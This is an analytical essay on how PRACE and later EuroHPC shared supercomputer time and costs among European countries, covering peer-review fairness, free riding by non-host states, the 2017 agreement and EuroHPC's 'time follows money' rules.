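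A proper test would compare success rates, country by country, among proposals of similar quality. PRACE's country statistics count winning projects and hours but not applications. They also divide the credit for each project, with 30 per cent going to the leader's country and the other 70 per cent split equally among all the participating centres. If a German leads a project with partners in Spain, the UK and the US, Germany gets 47.5 per cent of the credit and the others get 17.5 per cent each. This is a sensible way to measure who took part, but it makes it hard to tell which countries led the winning projects.

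The British report contains the most useful figures. By June 2012 British applicants had a success rate of 39 per cent, against an average of 56 per cent for everyone. Britain had submitted 12.3 per cent of the proposals that met PRACE's quality standard but won only 8.6 per cent of the hours. (The hosts still thought that 8.6 per cent was too much for a country that offered no Tier-0 machine.)

So British proposals did worse than others, and part of the shortfall seems to have arisen after they passed the quality threshold. This could mean bias, but the proposals may also have passed narrowly, asked for fewer hours or chosen the most crowded machines. Comparing hours with proposals is also imprecise, since one large project can change the result a lot, and PRACE's largest single award at the time, 144 million core hours, went to a British climate project. Inexperience doesn't easily explain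 the British result either, since Britain had machines of its own that would have qualified as Tier-0. These figures cover one country over two years and don't prove that the committee favoured the hosts, but they are better evidence on the question than PRACE's figure for foreign projects.

There is also some evidence that host countries supplied most of the applicants. PRACE received 90 proposals for a special competition on COVID-19, and 62 came from the five hosts, including 26 from Italy and 19 from Spain. The epidemic hit those two countries early and hard, so they may have had more reason than usual to apply. In ordinary calls, the winning project leaders came from 11 countries in the 8th call, 12 in the 15th and 16 in the 21st. PRACE had about 25 members in 2017, so roughly half had no winning leader in the 15th call.

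The rules favoured experienced groups, whatever their country. Reviewers considered a team's record and recent publications, and applicants had to list what they had achieved with earlier allocations. PRACE awarded computer time but no money, as UKRI, the British research funder, told its scientists, so groups had to find salaries elsewhere. On average, 73 per cent of PRACE's users said they had other funding for the same work. A group that had already won a grant could apply with staff in place, so one funder's approval may have helped it gain another's.

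All of this is legitimate if the goal is to get results from an expensive machine. A team that has used 50 million core hours well is a lower risk than one that has never done so. But that experience often comes from having had access to large machines, so a competition that rewards it can widen the gap between teams with and without access, even if every reviewer judges fairly.

PRACE answered that newcomers kept applying. In 2021 more than half of the proposals came from people who had never led one before. This shows that the competition did not deter them, but it does not show that they won as often as established users.

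PRACE responded with training and technical help. Six training centres opened at first, in Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK, and four more followed in 2017 in the Czech Republic, Greece, Ireland and the Netherlands. Nearly 23,000 people had attended free of charge by the end of 2021. According to CORDIS, from March 2017 the General Partners also paid for High Level Support Teams, specialists at the host centres who helped users improve their programs. *Call for Proposals reflects magnitude of PRACE 2* (insideHPC, 2017) reported that three promising projects in the 14th call, which weren't yet making full use of a Tier-0 machine, received this help along with their hours.

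PRACE credits Preparatory Access with reducing the number of proposals that fell below the quality threshold. This is plausible, but PRACE also says stiffer competition made applicants work harder on their proposals, and nobody separated the two effects. Attendance figures can't show whether people from countries without large machines became more likely to win computer time.

The second phase also restricted competition for its hours to project leaders from host countries and from General Partners that contributed to the programme. The committee could still choose among them on merit, but even an outstanding applicant from a country that had not contributed could no longer apply for those hours.

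### Urgency, public benefit and other goals

Ranking by excellence also left out considerations that have little to do with nationality, such as urgency. A researcher who missed the 30 April 2019 deadline could expect to start no earlier than 2 April 2020, through the next call. That delay is tolerable for a turbulence study that would be just as useful a year later, but not for research that has to inform a decision next month.

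PRACE's normal review had no way to move an individual urgent proposal ahead of the others, so PRACE opened a separate fast track for COVID-19 research in March 2020. A scientific committee evaluated proposals within a week. PRACE (2020) suggested projects of three to six months and 30 to 50 million core hours. Over the following year, 33 of the 90 proposals won time, totalling more than half a billion core hours, for work on drugs, vaccines and the spread of the virus. The hosts could therefore act quickly once they had agreed that something was urgent.

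It was unclear how much public benefit counted in the review. PRACE promised in its 2012 principles to consider potential impact on science and the economy, and its 2019 application form asked applicants to describe their project's societal importance. Yet Giuffreda and Marsella told applicants that excellence was "the single decisive criterion". If a flood model and a particle physics calculation were equally good science, the committee had no stated rule for preferring the flood model because it might save lives. In the 15th call, 18 of the 46 projects were in chemistry and materials and 2 were in Earth system science. These numbers show that PRACE had no mechanism for steering hours towards a chosen problem, but they don't show a bias against climate research, since far fewer climate scientists may have applied.

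Segers, then on PRACE's board, described an "eternal struggle" between "heavenly Science" and "mundane Economics". He also acknowledged that PRACE could say little about the results. It had chosen its performance indicators after building the infrastructure, its older records were not organised for measuring them, and users did not always mention PRACE in their papers. PRACE could count projects, hours and publications, but it could not tell from these whether the winners did more valuable work than the best rejected applicants would have done.

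When PRACE wanted to serve a goal other than excellence, it generally set hours aside for it and did not ask the committee to weigh the two. It reserved 0.5 per cent of its time for Centres of Excellence, which were research consortia selected by the European Commission. Companies could apply from 2012 if they published their results, but those without an academic partner could each get at most 5 per cent of a single machine. Until the 18th call, companies competed directly with academics. From the 19th, PRACE gave company-led projects priority on 10 per cent of the hours, and industrial use rose over that call and the next two.

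## Who paid for PRACE: the hosts' burden and the 2017 settlement

PRACE's committee awarded hours on machines that a few states bought and ran at their own expense. France, Germany, Italy and Spain pledged machine time worth up to €400 million for 2010 to 2015. The other members paid an annual fee, and the European Commission gave grants for training and technical help.

### The first pledge

F. Berberich described PRACE's finances in CoPoRI's *Exchange of Experience Session II on Sustainability* (2013), a set of notes by managers of large European research facilities. Each host had signed a binding commitment to contribute €100 million in kind over five years. A supercomputer cost €40 million to €60 million to buy and lasted three to five years, so a host would need a replacement before the commitment ended or soon after.

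The €100 million was measured as total cost of ownership, the cost of buying a machine and running it for its lifetime. Suppose a machine costs €50 million to buy and €40 million to run for five years. A host that gives PRACE 60 per cent of the machine's time contributes 0.6 × €90 million = €54 million.

Under this method, hosts got credit for what they spent, whereas DECI had credited countries for how much computing their machines could do. A host with expensive electricity would get more credit for the same calculation than a host with cheaper electricity. But a finance ministry can check a cost, and the hosts didn't have to agree on how many Spanish core hours equal one German core hour.

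According to CORDIS, the four hosts had provided over 11 billion core hours by the time PRACE was moving to its second phase. Dividing €400 million by 11 billion gives about 3.6 cents per core hour. This is a rough estimate, because the hosts probably supplied some of those hours after 2015 and may not have spent the full €400 million.

It is unclear whether each host delivered its share. Germany supplied the first machine in 2010 and the other three hosts added theirs gradually, so the hours on offer kept rising until the 6th call. By February 2013 the four countries had six machines. But PRACE gives only a ceiling for the hosts' contribution, "up to" €400 million, and its statistics break down the hours by the winners' countries, not by host. The founding agreement had a procurement plan attached, but PRACE kept it confidential even from organisations applying to join.

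The EU's grants came to about €14 million a year, much less than the €80 million a year the hosts had pledged. PRACE's *Introduction* puts the cost of its support projects at €132 million from 2010 to 2019, of which the Commission paid €125 million. The grants paid for training, help with programs, the running of DECI and studies of new hardware, but not for the Tier-0 machines.

The €7 million this leaves for everyone else looks too low. According to PRACE's project budgets, the Commission paid €18 million of the €35.4 million for the project that began in 2011 and €19 million of the €26.8 million for the next. Others therefore had to provide about €25 million for those two projects alone.

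### The free-rider problem

Under PRACE's first rules, researchers could win supercomputer time whether or not their country had provided a machine. This gave every government a reason to let other countries buy the machines.

Suppose a country's researchers win 8 per cent of the pooled computing time, however much their government contributes. If the government adds €100 million of machine time, its own researchers get about €8 million of it and foreign researchers get the rest. A government that considered only computing time would therefore keep the machine for its own researchers, who would still get 8 per cent of what other countries provide, but if every government did this there would be no pool.

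The four hosts could still break even as a group if their own researchers won all the computing time. If the hosts contributed equally, each would need a quarter of the hours to get back what it had put in. Any time that went to researchers in other countries was a net cost to the hosts.

Britain was the clearest case. Its researchers had won 8.6 per cent of the hours by mid-2012. At that share, a full €400 million of machine time would have given them about €34 million worth over five years, which makes the hosts' complaints understandable.

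In the General Partners' defence, all of them paid fees, and many also gave time on national machines, as Britain did on a large scale through DECI. They also had little influence over what the hosts bought, because the hosts had to fit their purchases for PRACE into national plans. Britain's advisory council complained that Germany and France dominated. Free hours were also of little use to researchers whose programs couldn't run well on the largest machines, a problem that was more common in countries without such machines.

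The Commission seems to have taken both sides' concerns seriously. In its call for the next round of support, reproduced by up2europe, it asked PRACE for "inclusive and equitable governance" and an auditable cost model for the computing centres.

PRACE's *D2.2.1*, a planning report from its first years, already named long-term funding as a major problem and treated the interests of hosts and non-hosts as separate constraints on any reform. It compared two extreme arrangements, the "Cycles" model and the "Operator" model. The names suggest that members would supply hours on their own machines under the first, and that PRACE would run machines itself under the second. PRACE stayed with national machines.

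PRACE could also have charged countries for what their scientists used. Managers of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Germany, told the same CoPoRI workshop that the countries' research bodies would split its running costs according to their shares in the facility and how much their scientists used it. Under such a rule, Britain would have paid for its 8.6 per cent. But PRACE would have needed an agreed way to measure each country's use, and it was unhappy with the one it had.

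The pledges then ran out before the members had agreed on what should follow. In February 2013 Berberich wrote that PRACE was looking for a mix of members' contributions and EU funds for the years after 2015. To persuade governments, PRACE had to show that it had met its goals and that scientists still needed the machines, so it updated its account of scientists' needs up to 2020.

Starting with the 10th call, PRACE offered fewer hours. It found that applications fell too, because researchers expected more competition for the remaining hours. The hosts provided extra hours in the 12th and 13th calls while they prepared the next agreement. This helped, but researchers planning several years of work couldn't count on the extra hours.

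### The agreement of March 2017

On 3 March 2017 PRACE's council ratified a second phase, PRACE 2, to run until 2020. Cineca's *PRACE2* (2017) gives its terms. Five hosts, now including Switzerland, would provide machine time and planned to increase it to 75 million node hours a year, equal to about 8,600 nodes running continuously. The General Partners that signed would pay for the High Level Support Teams, and scientists from countries that had not signed could join projects but not lead them.

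The agreement made further contributions a condition of entry, so a country could no longer compete for the hours by paying only its membership fee. But unlike DECI's guarantee, it did not visibly tie what a country could win to what it had contributed. A General Partner with excellent scientists could pay for a few specialists and win machine time worth far more than they cost. This kept merit as the rule for choosing projects but left part of the hosts' original complaint unanswered.

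PRACE may have had further rules that it did not publish. Its announcement doesn't include a minimum contribution for hosts, like the first phase's €100 million, or a limit on how much computer time each country could win. But Bogaerts, PRACE's managing director, wrote in his 2018 slides that the review took account of "PRACE 2 Programme settings". These may be the partners' agreements that Giuffreda and Marsella mentioned. Applicants therefore couldn't tell whether their country's contribution affected their chances.

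Staff time is also hard to compare with machine time. PRACE's *D2.3.1*, a report on in-kind contributions, considered options including letting the contributor price a month of someone's work, having PRACE set the price, or having PRACE suggest a maximum. The report favoured choosing a method case by case, which made it easier to accept different kinds of help but harder to show that two partners had given the same amount.

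Bogaerts reported in 2018 that 21 of 25 members contributed to PRACE 2. PRACE's list of contributors also has 21 entries (five hosts and sixteen General Partners), but Italy is in both groups, so the list covers only 20 countries. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Israel, Luxembourg and Turkey are the members missing from it.

PRACE does not seem to have excluded outsiders completely. Science|Business' *PRACE's 14th call drives forward broad range of research* reports that two projects led from New Zealand and the United States won time in the first PRACE 2 call. Researchers had applied to that call before the council ratified the agreement. In the 24th call, a group in Istanbul won 118 million core hours. Turkey may have started contributing after PRACE drew up its undated list, or PRACE may have made an exception.

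The support teams were meant to help with the General Partners' lack of skills, but they directly helped few projects. In the 21st call, three of the 51 winners received their help, according to Scientific Computing World, the same number as in the 14th. These counts leave out the teams' work on improving programs that several groups might use. Still, the specialists worked at the hosts' centres, so the General Partners were partly paying to build expertise in countries that already had more of it.

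### Why Switzerland became a host

Switzerland had belonged to PRACE from the beginning without offering a Tier-0 machine. Free riding alone does not explain why it stopped being a General Partner. CSCS (2017), the Swiss national centre, gave its reasons when it announced the change.

The Swiss centre's machine, Piz Daint, was the only one in PRACE that combined GPUs and conventional processors on a large scale. Thomas Schulthess, the centre's director, expected hosting to raise its international profile and secure Swiss researchers' access to machines of other designs. DECI's members had joined for much the same reason. This is a better reason for a country with an unusual machine than for one whose machine resembles everyone else's.

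Swiss researchers also gave up a separate national route to computer time. Applications to CHRONOS, the CSCS national programme for its most demanding projects, would now go through PRACE. Scientists who had competed only within that programme had to compete with the rest of Europe, even for time on Piz Daint. In the 14th call, eight projects won close to 401 million core hours on the machine, about a fifth of all the hours PRACE awarded.

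CSCS was announcing good news, so it focused on the benefits. It did not say how much the contribution cost or what share of Piz Daint it would keep for Swiss use.

### What the 63 per cent counts

In October 2018 Bogaerts reported that 63 per cent of the core hours PRACE had awarded, or about 12 billion, had gone to projects whose leader had a different "nationality" from the host's. This share would include leaders from one host country who used another host's machine, so it may overstate how much time the hosts gave to countries without large machines.

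"Nationality" here almost certainly means the country of the leader's institution, as it does in PRACE's later figure of 62 per cent. A Greek physicist leading a project at a university in Munich would count as German, whatever her colleagues' nationalities.

Like the later figure, this one includes time that the hosts swapped among themselves. The eight winners that PRACE described in detail from its 24th call show how much including swapped time can change such a figure.

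| Leader's institution | Machine | Core hours (millions) | Foreign project? | Leader from a non-host country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Italy | 117.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Spain | Germany | 108.0 | Yes | No |
| Sweden | Switzerland | 70.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Germany | 48.0 | Yes | Yes |
| France | France | 35.6 | No | No |
| Spain | Germany | 31.4 | Yes | No |
| Switzerland | Spain | 20.0 | Yes | No |
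| United Kingdom | France | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |

By PRACE's definition, 92 per cent of these hours went to foreign projects, but only 56 per cent went to projects led from countries that provided no Tier-0 machine. PRACE picked these eight projects for publicity, so neither percentage is a good estimate for the whole call.

The 37 per cent of hours that went to domestic projects is also higher than expected. If four hosts contributed equally and scientists chose machines without regard to country, the domestic share would be at most a quarter. Some of the excess must come from the early calls, when Germany had the only machine, and from hosts that both contributed and won more hours than the others. Scientists may also have preferred machines they already knew, since they had to submit timings of their programs with their proposals.

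A host's net contribution was the hours it provided minus the hours its researchers won anywhere in PRACE. Spain shows how much this could vary between calls. insideHPC's *MareNostrum provides 470 million core hours to European scientists* (2018) reports that Spain provided 470 million core hours in the 16th call and its scientists won 130 million, a net contribution of 340 million. In the previous call, Spanish scientists won over 400 million, about a quarter of everything PRACE awarded, and 11 of their 14 eligible proposals succeeded.

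Spain's winnings fell by about two thirds from one call to the next. Some of the difference may be due to the machines, because a core hour in Switzerland is not equal to one in Spain. To judge whether hosting was worth the money, a ministry would need several years of figures, converted to a common unit.

BSC, the Spanish centre, publicised its contribution rather than presenting it as a burden, announcing the results of the 15th call under the title *Spain becomes the country that allocates more calculation hours to European science*. A host can benefit from such publicity, which a count of hours leaves out, and this may partly explain why all four original hosts signed up again in 2017.

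### How PRACE stopped allocating time

PRACE 2 was due to end in 2020, but PRACE extended it several times, and it ended on 31 March 2023, according to Bogaerts's (2025) talk, *PRACE's shift to a user-centric association*. Projects from the 24th and last call had access until that day and brought the total number of projects since 2010 to 947. PRACE reported awarding about 35 billion core hours by then, while Bogaerts gave a figure of over 32.5 billion.

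The hosts stopped giving PRACE time to distribute. Bogaerts presented this as a result of EuroHPC's arrival but did not explain why. The EU and its partner states had founded EuroHPC in 2018, after the Commission argued that European countries were investing too little in supercomputers and coordinating poorly. A state that hosted a EuroHPC machine could get European money towards buying it. Under PRACE, the host state had paid for the machine on its own and then given away part of the time, so it is not surprising that the hosts lost interest in renewing the arrangement.

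PRACE also lost its main funding for support work. The Commission had paid €24 million of the €29.5 million budget for PRACE's sixth support project, which began in May 2019 and was due to last 32 months. EuroHPC then took over the funding and divided training, user support and other tasks among separate calls and contracts. Bogaerts described PRACE's new position as "just another actor or service provider".

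PRACE became an association of users and computing centres under statutes that its council approved in September 2023. It now publishes assessments of what scientists and companies need from supercomputers, gives awards and represents users in discussions with EuroHPC. It still helps to run peer review, but now for time on EuroHPC's machines. Under a contract signed in February 2024, it runs the online system through which researchers apply for that time.

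The organisations that represented France, Germany and Spain as hosts have left PRACE and do not appear in its *Current Members* (2025). CINECA and ETH Zurich, which represented Italy and Switzerland, are still members, and the German centre at Jülich is a member in its own right.

PRACE's membership fee for 2026 is €50,000 for an organisation that brings a group of others with it, €15,000 for a large organisation that joins alone and €3,000 for a small one. With the members PRACE had in November 2025, these fees would raise about €600,000 a year. Each of the original hosts had pledged an average of €20 million a year in machine time.

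PRACE has considered distributing computing time again, for example to early-career researchers and particular scientific communities, but it would first need someone to provide the machines. One motive is to keep its place on the European list of major research infrastructures, which it joined in 2006.

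## Buying machines jointly: EuroHPC's rules on cost and time, 2018 to 2021

PRACE's members ratified their second agreement on 3 March 2017. Twenty days later, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain signed a declaration in Rome that they would acquire supercomputers together. By January 2018, six more countries had signed, including Switzerland, so all five PRACE hosts were planning another way to pay for large machines.

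The declaration led to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation* (2018), a draft law to set up EuroHPC as a joint undertaking. The EU creates joint undertakings by law to run programmes with states and industry. The Council, where member states' ministers vote, adopted the law on 28 September 2018. It came into force a month later, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *European high-performance computing joint undertaking* (2018).

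### The Commission's case

The Commission argued that the EU and its member states were underspending on supercomputing by €500 million to €750 million a year compared with the United States, China and Japan. The EU and its members planned their purchases separately and had no way to buy machines jointly. None of the world's best supercomputers was in the EU, and its machines relied on foreign technology. Scientists and companies that couldn't get enough time in Europe were taking their data to machines elsewhere, which was a particular concern when the data included health records or trade secrets.

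The spending gap shows how far Europe was behind its rivals, but not how much computing its scientists needed. The Commission had better evidence for its claim that demand exceeded supply, since PRACE's applicants were asking for about twice the available time. But PRACE didn't charge for its hours, and people usually ask for more of something when it's free.

The first budget was also much smaller than the shortfall. The EU offered up to €486 million in total, less than the Commission's lowest estimate of the shortfall for a single year. At least €190 million of this was for research grants and administration, leaving at most €296 million for machines. The states were to match the €486 million, but the Commission assured them they could largely use money they already planned to spend on supercomputers. Some of the joint investment would therefore have happened without EuroHPC.

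### What the Commission compared it with

The Commission compared three options: keeping and revising the existing programmes, setting up a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (a legal form that lets states run a research facility together), or creating a joint undertaking. It ruled out others on legal grounds, including an intergovernmental organisation and a structure like that of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. It concluded that only a joint undertaking did well on all its criteria. A joint undertaking could buy and own machines, hold its members to their commitments and award research grants.

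EuroHPC would also make the Commission's work easier. The Commission was running its supercomputing policy through several programmes and had to negotiate with four committees, which EuroHPC would replace with one governing board.

The *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2018), from the European Commission's internal reviewers, was "positive with reservations". According to the Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), the board objected that the draft did not make clear what decision it was meant to inform, drew too few lessons from earlier joint projects and did not explain how the new body would work. The Commission rewrote much of the draft in response.

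The board also told the Commission to concentrate on the choice of legal form, and saw no need to justify the decision to invest jointly, except as background. The assessment is therefore much weaker evidence that buying machines together works better than sharing national ones. For example, the EU could have paid PRACE's hosts for the hours they gave away, but the Commission did not list this as a separate option, though it might have fitted under "revising the existing programmes".

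Some of the benefits the Commission promised from EuroHPC correspond to weaknesses in PRACE, although it did not present EuroHPC as a remedy for them. In its proposal, the Commission described PRACE as something to build on and expected it to keep "a decisive role" in providing access. In the impact assessment, it promised researchers a guaranteed supply of computing time in the short, medium and long term. PRACE's hosts had made commitments for five years and then offered fewer hours while they negotiated the next agreement. The Commission also promised computing centres a European plan for which designs to buy, whereas PRACE's hosts had chosen their machines to fit national plans. The European plan was meant to avoid "isolated and uncoordinated procurements" that could leave Europe dependent on a single supplier.

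In August 2017 the Commission opened an online consultation, which drew almost 100 replies and "overwhelming support". Most of the groups the Commission approached were users, computing centres and suppliers, who all stood to gain from more spending on supercomputers. Their support is therefore weak evidence for this particular arrangement.

### Time follows money

The EU replaced the first law three years later with the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which it has since amended, mainly for AI. The 2021 version states most clearly EuroHPC's basic rule that whoever pays for a share of a machine gets the same share of its time.

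The rule covers two main classes of machine. A high-end machine can carry out at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second, a level called exascale, and a mid-range machine is at most ten times slower. The Union (the EU as a payer, separate from its member states) covers up to 50 per cent of the cost of buying and running a high-end machine, and up to 35 per cent for a mid-range one. Its share of the time is

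Union's share of time = Union's payment ÷ total cost of ownership

The total cost of ownership includes maintenance and other running costs until the host takes over the machine, or until EuroHPC sells or scraps it. The hosting state gets the rest of the time. If several states form a hosting consortium to pay the national part together, they agree among themselves how to divide that time.

In an invented example, a high-end machine costs €500 million over its lifetime. The Union pays €250 million, and states A, B and C pay €150 million, €75 million and €25 million. The machine has 10,000 nodes, and the states divide their half in proportion to what they paid. If the machine never stopped, each payer would get the following:

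| Payer | Payment (€ millions) | Share of time | Node hours a year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 250 | 50% | 43.8 |
| State A | 150 | 30% | 26.3 |
| State B | 75 | 15% | 13.1 |
| State C | 25 | 5% | 4.4 |

Suppose state D wants to join after EuroHPC has chosen the host. The host may invite it if the Commission agrees. D pays €50 million, and A's bill falls to €100 million. A now gets 20 per cent of the time and D gets 10 per cent. The Union keeps its 50 per cent, because the regulation doesn't allow a state that joins later to reduce it.

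Under this rule, EuroHPC does not need the exchange rates between machines that DECI and PRACE needed. The payers share the hours of one machine, so nobody has to compare an hour on a machine in Finland with an hour on one in Spain. The hosting agreement must still specify how to count time on a machine that has both GPUs and ordinary processors.

It also changes the free-rider problem. Under PRACE, a government might have added €100 million of machine time to the pool and seen its own researchers win €8 million of it. Under EuroHPC, State A pays €150 million and gets time worth that amount, however well its researchers do in European competitions. Its researchers can also compete for the Union's half of the machine. If they win a fifth of that half, they will use another 10 per cent of the machine, or 40 per cent in all.

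The EU has bought the hours that are open to all of Europe. Countries without a machine help pay for them through the EU budget, so they are no longer using time that a few hosts provided at their own expense. Some countries will still get more out of the EU's share than they put into the budget, and others less. But governments already accept this for other EU spending, and it is easier to defend than asking a host to give away time on its own machine.

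### Where the proportions become less exact

Nobody knows a machine's running costs in advance. Suppose the €500 million in the example consisted of €300 million for the purchase and €200 million for running it, and higher electricity prices then raise the running costs to €300 million, bringing the total to €600 million. If the Union pays no more than its original €250 million, it has covered about 42 per cent of the cost. Read literally, the regulation would cut its share of the machine's time to the same percentage. The host must have its running costs audited, which would reveal the overrun, but the main articles on hosting and access set out no procedure for recalculating the shares.

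This gives both the hosts and the Union a reason to want accurate estimates. The regulation calls for applicants to provide an accurate estimate of running costs and a way to verify it. It also recommends keeping the EuroHPC machine separate from the centre's national machines, physically if possible, so that the centre can't charge one machine's costs to the other.

The calculation also leaves out some European money. A state may pay its part with grants from the EU's regional funds, and the 2021 regulation counts these as national contributions. For example, if a mid-range machine costs €100 million, the Union pays €35 million through EuroHPC and the state pays €65 million, of which €40 million might come from regional funds. The state then gets 65 per cent of the machine's time and the Union 35 per cent, although EU programmes paid €75 million and the state's own budget only €25 million.

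This helps poorer countries, which receive most of the regional money and might otherwise be unable to host a machine. Neither DECI nor PRACE had helped countries buy machines. EuroHPC's rule is therefore less strict than "time follows money" suggests, and the exception looks deliberate.

### LUMI: a consortium of ten

Ten countries formed a hosting consortium under the 2018 rules for LUMI, the machine in Finland that Czech researchers can reach by two routes. The Union paid about half of LUMI's cost and Finland about a quarter. Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland paid the rest. The consortium members divide their half of the computing time according to what each paid.

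The result resembles the invented example, except that Finland has more small partners. Those nine countries have an average of less than 3 per cent of the machine each, but most of them would have struggled to buy such a machine alone, and each decides which researchers use its share.

A EuroHPC machine must be located in an EU member state, so Iceland, Norway and Switzerland cannot host one. Joining a consortium lets such countries buy a guaranteed share of a machine instead. Finland hosts LUMI and gets the largest national share, but it also runs the machine for nine partners and the rest of Europe.

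### What changed between 2018 and 2021

The table compares the 2021 rules with those in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2018/1488* (2018).

| | 2018 regulation | 2021 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU contribution to EuroHPC | €486 million | €3,081 million |
| Largest machines | Pre-exascale, more than a tenth of exascale speed | High-end, at least exascale |
| Union pays for the largest machines | Up to 50% of buying and running costs | Up to 50% of buying and running costs |
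| Union pays for smaller machines | Up to 35% of the purchase price | Up to 35% of buying and running costs |
| Union's time on smaller machines | In proportion to its part of the purchase price | In proportion to its part of buying and running costs |
| Hosting more than once | One machine per state | After five years |
| States that join a consortium late | May pay only "a marginal fraction" of the cost of a pre-exascale machine | No such limit, but the Commission must agree |

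Under the 2021 rules, the Union has to pay more for the same share of time on a smaller machine. Suppose the machine costs €60 million to buy and €40 million to run. Under the 2018 rules, the Union could pay 35 per cent of the purchase price, or €21 million, and get 35 per cent of the time. The host would have paid the other 79 per cent of the full cost and kept 65 per cent of the time. Under the 2021 rules, the Union has to pay 35 per cent of the full cost, or €35 million, for the same share.

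So hosts of smaller machines got a worse deal in 2018 than hosts of larger ones, whose running costs counted from the start. The hosts of smaller machines were often states with less money. They still gained if they could not have bought the machine without the Union's €21 million, but they were subsidising users in the rest of Europe, much as PRACE's hosts had.

The 2018 regulation also kept part of PRACE's approach by inviting states to give EuroHPC at least 20 per cent of the time on one or more of their national machines. These hours did not count towards a state's contribution. A government that gave them would have got nothing in return, which was even less than PRACE offered hosts. The 2021 regulation mentions national machines that states make available voluntarily, but it no longer suggests a percentage.

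Experience of sharing the machines played little part in the new rules. The EU replaced the first regulation mainly to give EuroHPC access to the EU budget for 2021 to 2027. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation* (2020) called the new law "in essence a continuation" and relied on the 2018 impact assessment, which the Commission considered still valid. The Commission added a paper on lessons from EuroHPC's first 20 months. But nobody could yet have known whether the division of time worked well, because EuroHPC did not begin allocating time across Europe until April 2021, seven months after the proposal and three months before the Council adopted it.

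Membership had grown faster than the number of machines. Thirteen countries had signed the declaration by January 2018, and 32 belonged to EuroHPC by September 2020. A country could join without paying for a machine, but only the Union and the states that contributed to the machines could vote on buying and running them. The 2018 regulation weighted those votes by contribution.

### Choosing a host and holding it to its promises

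EuroHPC chooses a computing centre before it buys the machine. Centres answer a public call, and independent experts evaluate them. The governing board, which represents the Union and the Participating States, then chooses. It considers the building, its security and network connections, the centre's experience with similar machines, the service it offers users and the total cost.

The centre must also show that its government, or the governments in its consortium, will cover their part of the cost for as long as EuroHPC owns the machine. Users can count on these commitments for that whole period, whereas PRACE's five-year pledges could end in the middle of a machine's life. EuroHPC's commitments don't guarantee that anyone will pay for the machine's successor.

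The centre, which the regulation calls the hosting entity, then signs a hosting agreement with EuroHPC. The agreement sets out the tests a new machine must pass, who is liable if something goes wrong, the standard of service, the Union's conditions of access and the method for counting hours. If the two sides dispute the agreement, the Court of Justice of the European Union decides.

Every host must arrange a certified audit of its running costs and of the time users receive. The 2018 regulation had required this audit only for the largest machines. By 31 January each year, the host must send the governing board an audit report and data on how the previous year's hours were used. DECI's managers had wanted a record like this, and PRACE's published statistics didn't show how many hours each host provided. EuroHPC's hosts must provide the record by law, so the board can check whether a host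 has given the Union's users less than their share.

The Commission can also put pressure on governments by reducing, suspending or ending the EU's funding for EuroHPC if states fail to contribute, pay only in part or pay late. Any of these steps would also hurt the states that had paid, but they give the Commission more leverage than PRACE seems to have had.

EuroHPC owns the high-end machines outright and shares ownership of the mid-range ones. After at least five years it can transfer a high-end machine to its host, which must pay for the machine's remaining value. A mid-range machine passes to the host once it has fully depreciated. The Union's claim to computing time presumably ends then, since the access rules apply only to machines that EuroHPC owns at least in part.

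### The five-year wait

A state that already hosts a high-end or mid-range machine can't compete to host the next generation until five years after EuroHPC selected it as a host. The wait is two years for quantum computers. The rule is meant to spread machines across the Union. Without it, the board's preference for experienced centres would tend to favour the same few countries.

In practice the wait has nearly the same effect as the old limit of one machine per state. EuroHPC could launch calls under the 2021 regulation only until the end of 2027, or 2028 in special cases. A state selected in 2023 would have become eligible again in 2028, when there might have been no more calls.

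The rule can force EuroHPC to pass over the most capable centre because its country has recently hosted a machine. A host can still enlarge its existing machine while it waits. It may apply for one upgrade, between one and three years after its selection, costing no more than 30 per cent of the machine's original purchase price. The Union can pay up to 35 per cent of the upgrade's cost, and it gets a matching share of the added capacity.

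The wait applied only to hosting. A country that had to wait could still join a consortium elsewhere and buy time on another country's machine, if the host invited it.

### Who can use the Union's share

Researchers and other users of any nationality qualify for the Union's share if they live or work in an EU member state or an associated country, meaning one with an agreement to take part in the relevant EU funding programme. That programme is Horizon 2020 for machines bought under the 2018 regulation, and Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme for later ones. A researcher in a country that joined only Horizon 2020 could therefore use an older EuroHPC machine but not a newer one.

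Public-sector users pay nothing. Companies also get free time for work connected with EU-funded research projects under those two later programmes. Small and medium-sized companies can also get free time to develop their own products. The regulation makes peer review the normal way to choose among applicants, and the governing board sets the details.

In return, users must follow the EU's open-science rules and share what they learn. Small and medium-sized companies working on their own products are exempt, presumably because few would use the machines to develop a new product if they had to publish the results. PRACE had required companies to publish.

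Other commercial users pay market prices, which help cover EuroHPC's running expenses. They can have at most 20 per cent of the Union's time on each machine. In the invented example, this is 10 per cent of the whole machine, or 8.8 million node hours a year. The EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)8* (2018) shows that the first regulation set the same limit. The cap protects researchers' access if the governing board wants to sell more hours to balance its budget. It doesn't apply to a state's own share of the time.

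The governing board must also track how much of the Union's time goes to each country and each type of user. If it finds the pattern unsatisfactory, it can move time between types of user or activity, or offer help to users who lack the skills to compete. The regulation gives these two remedies as examples and doesn't mention national quotas.

EuroHPC guarantees time to states and awards time on merit from separate shares of the same machine, whereas DECI had tried to do both with the same hours. A state's guaranteed time comes from the share it paid for, so judges don't have to reserve any of the Union's share for its researchers. But countries with experienced groups can still win most of the Union's time, as they probably won most of PRACE's. If the board responds by training users in other countries, the results may take years to show.

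### Exceptions to the competition

Some users can bypass peer review, because the board may set special rules for projects it considers strategic for the Union. The examples the Council of the European Union gave in 2021 included a project to share a million people's genomes, the Centres of Excellence that develop scientific software, and Destination Earth, which is building a detailed computer model of the planet. These projects need computing for years and would find it hard to plan around a competition they might lose.

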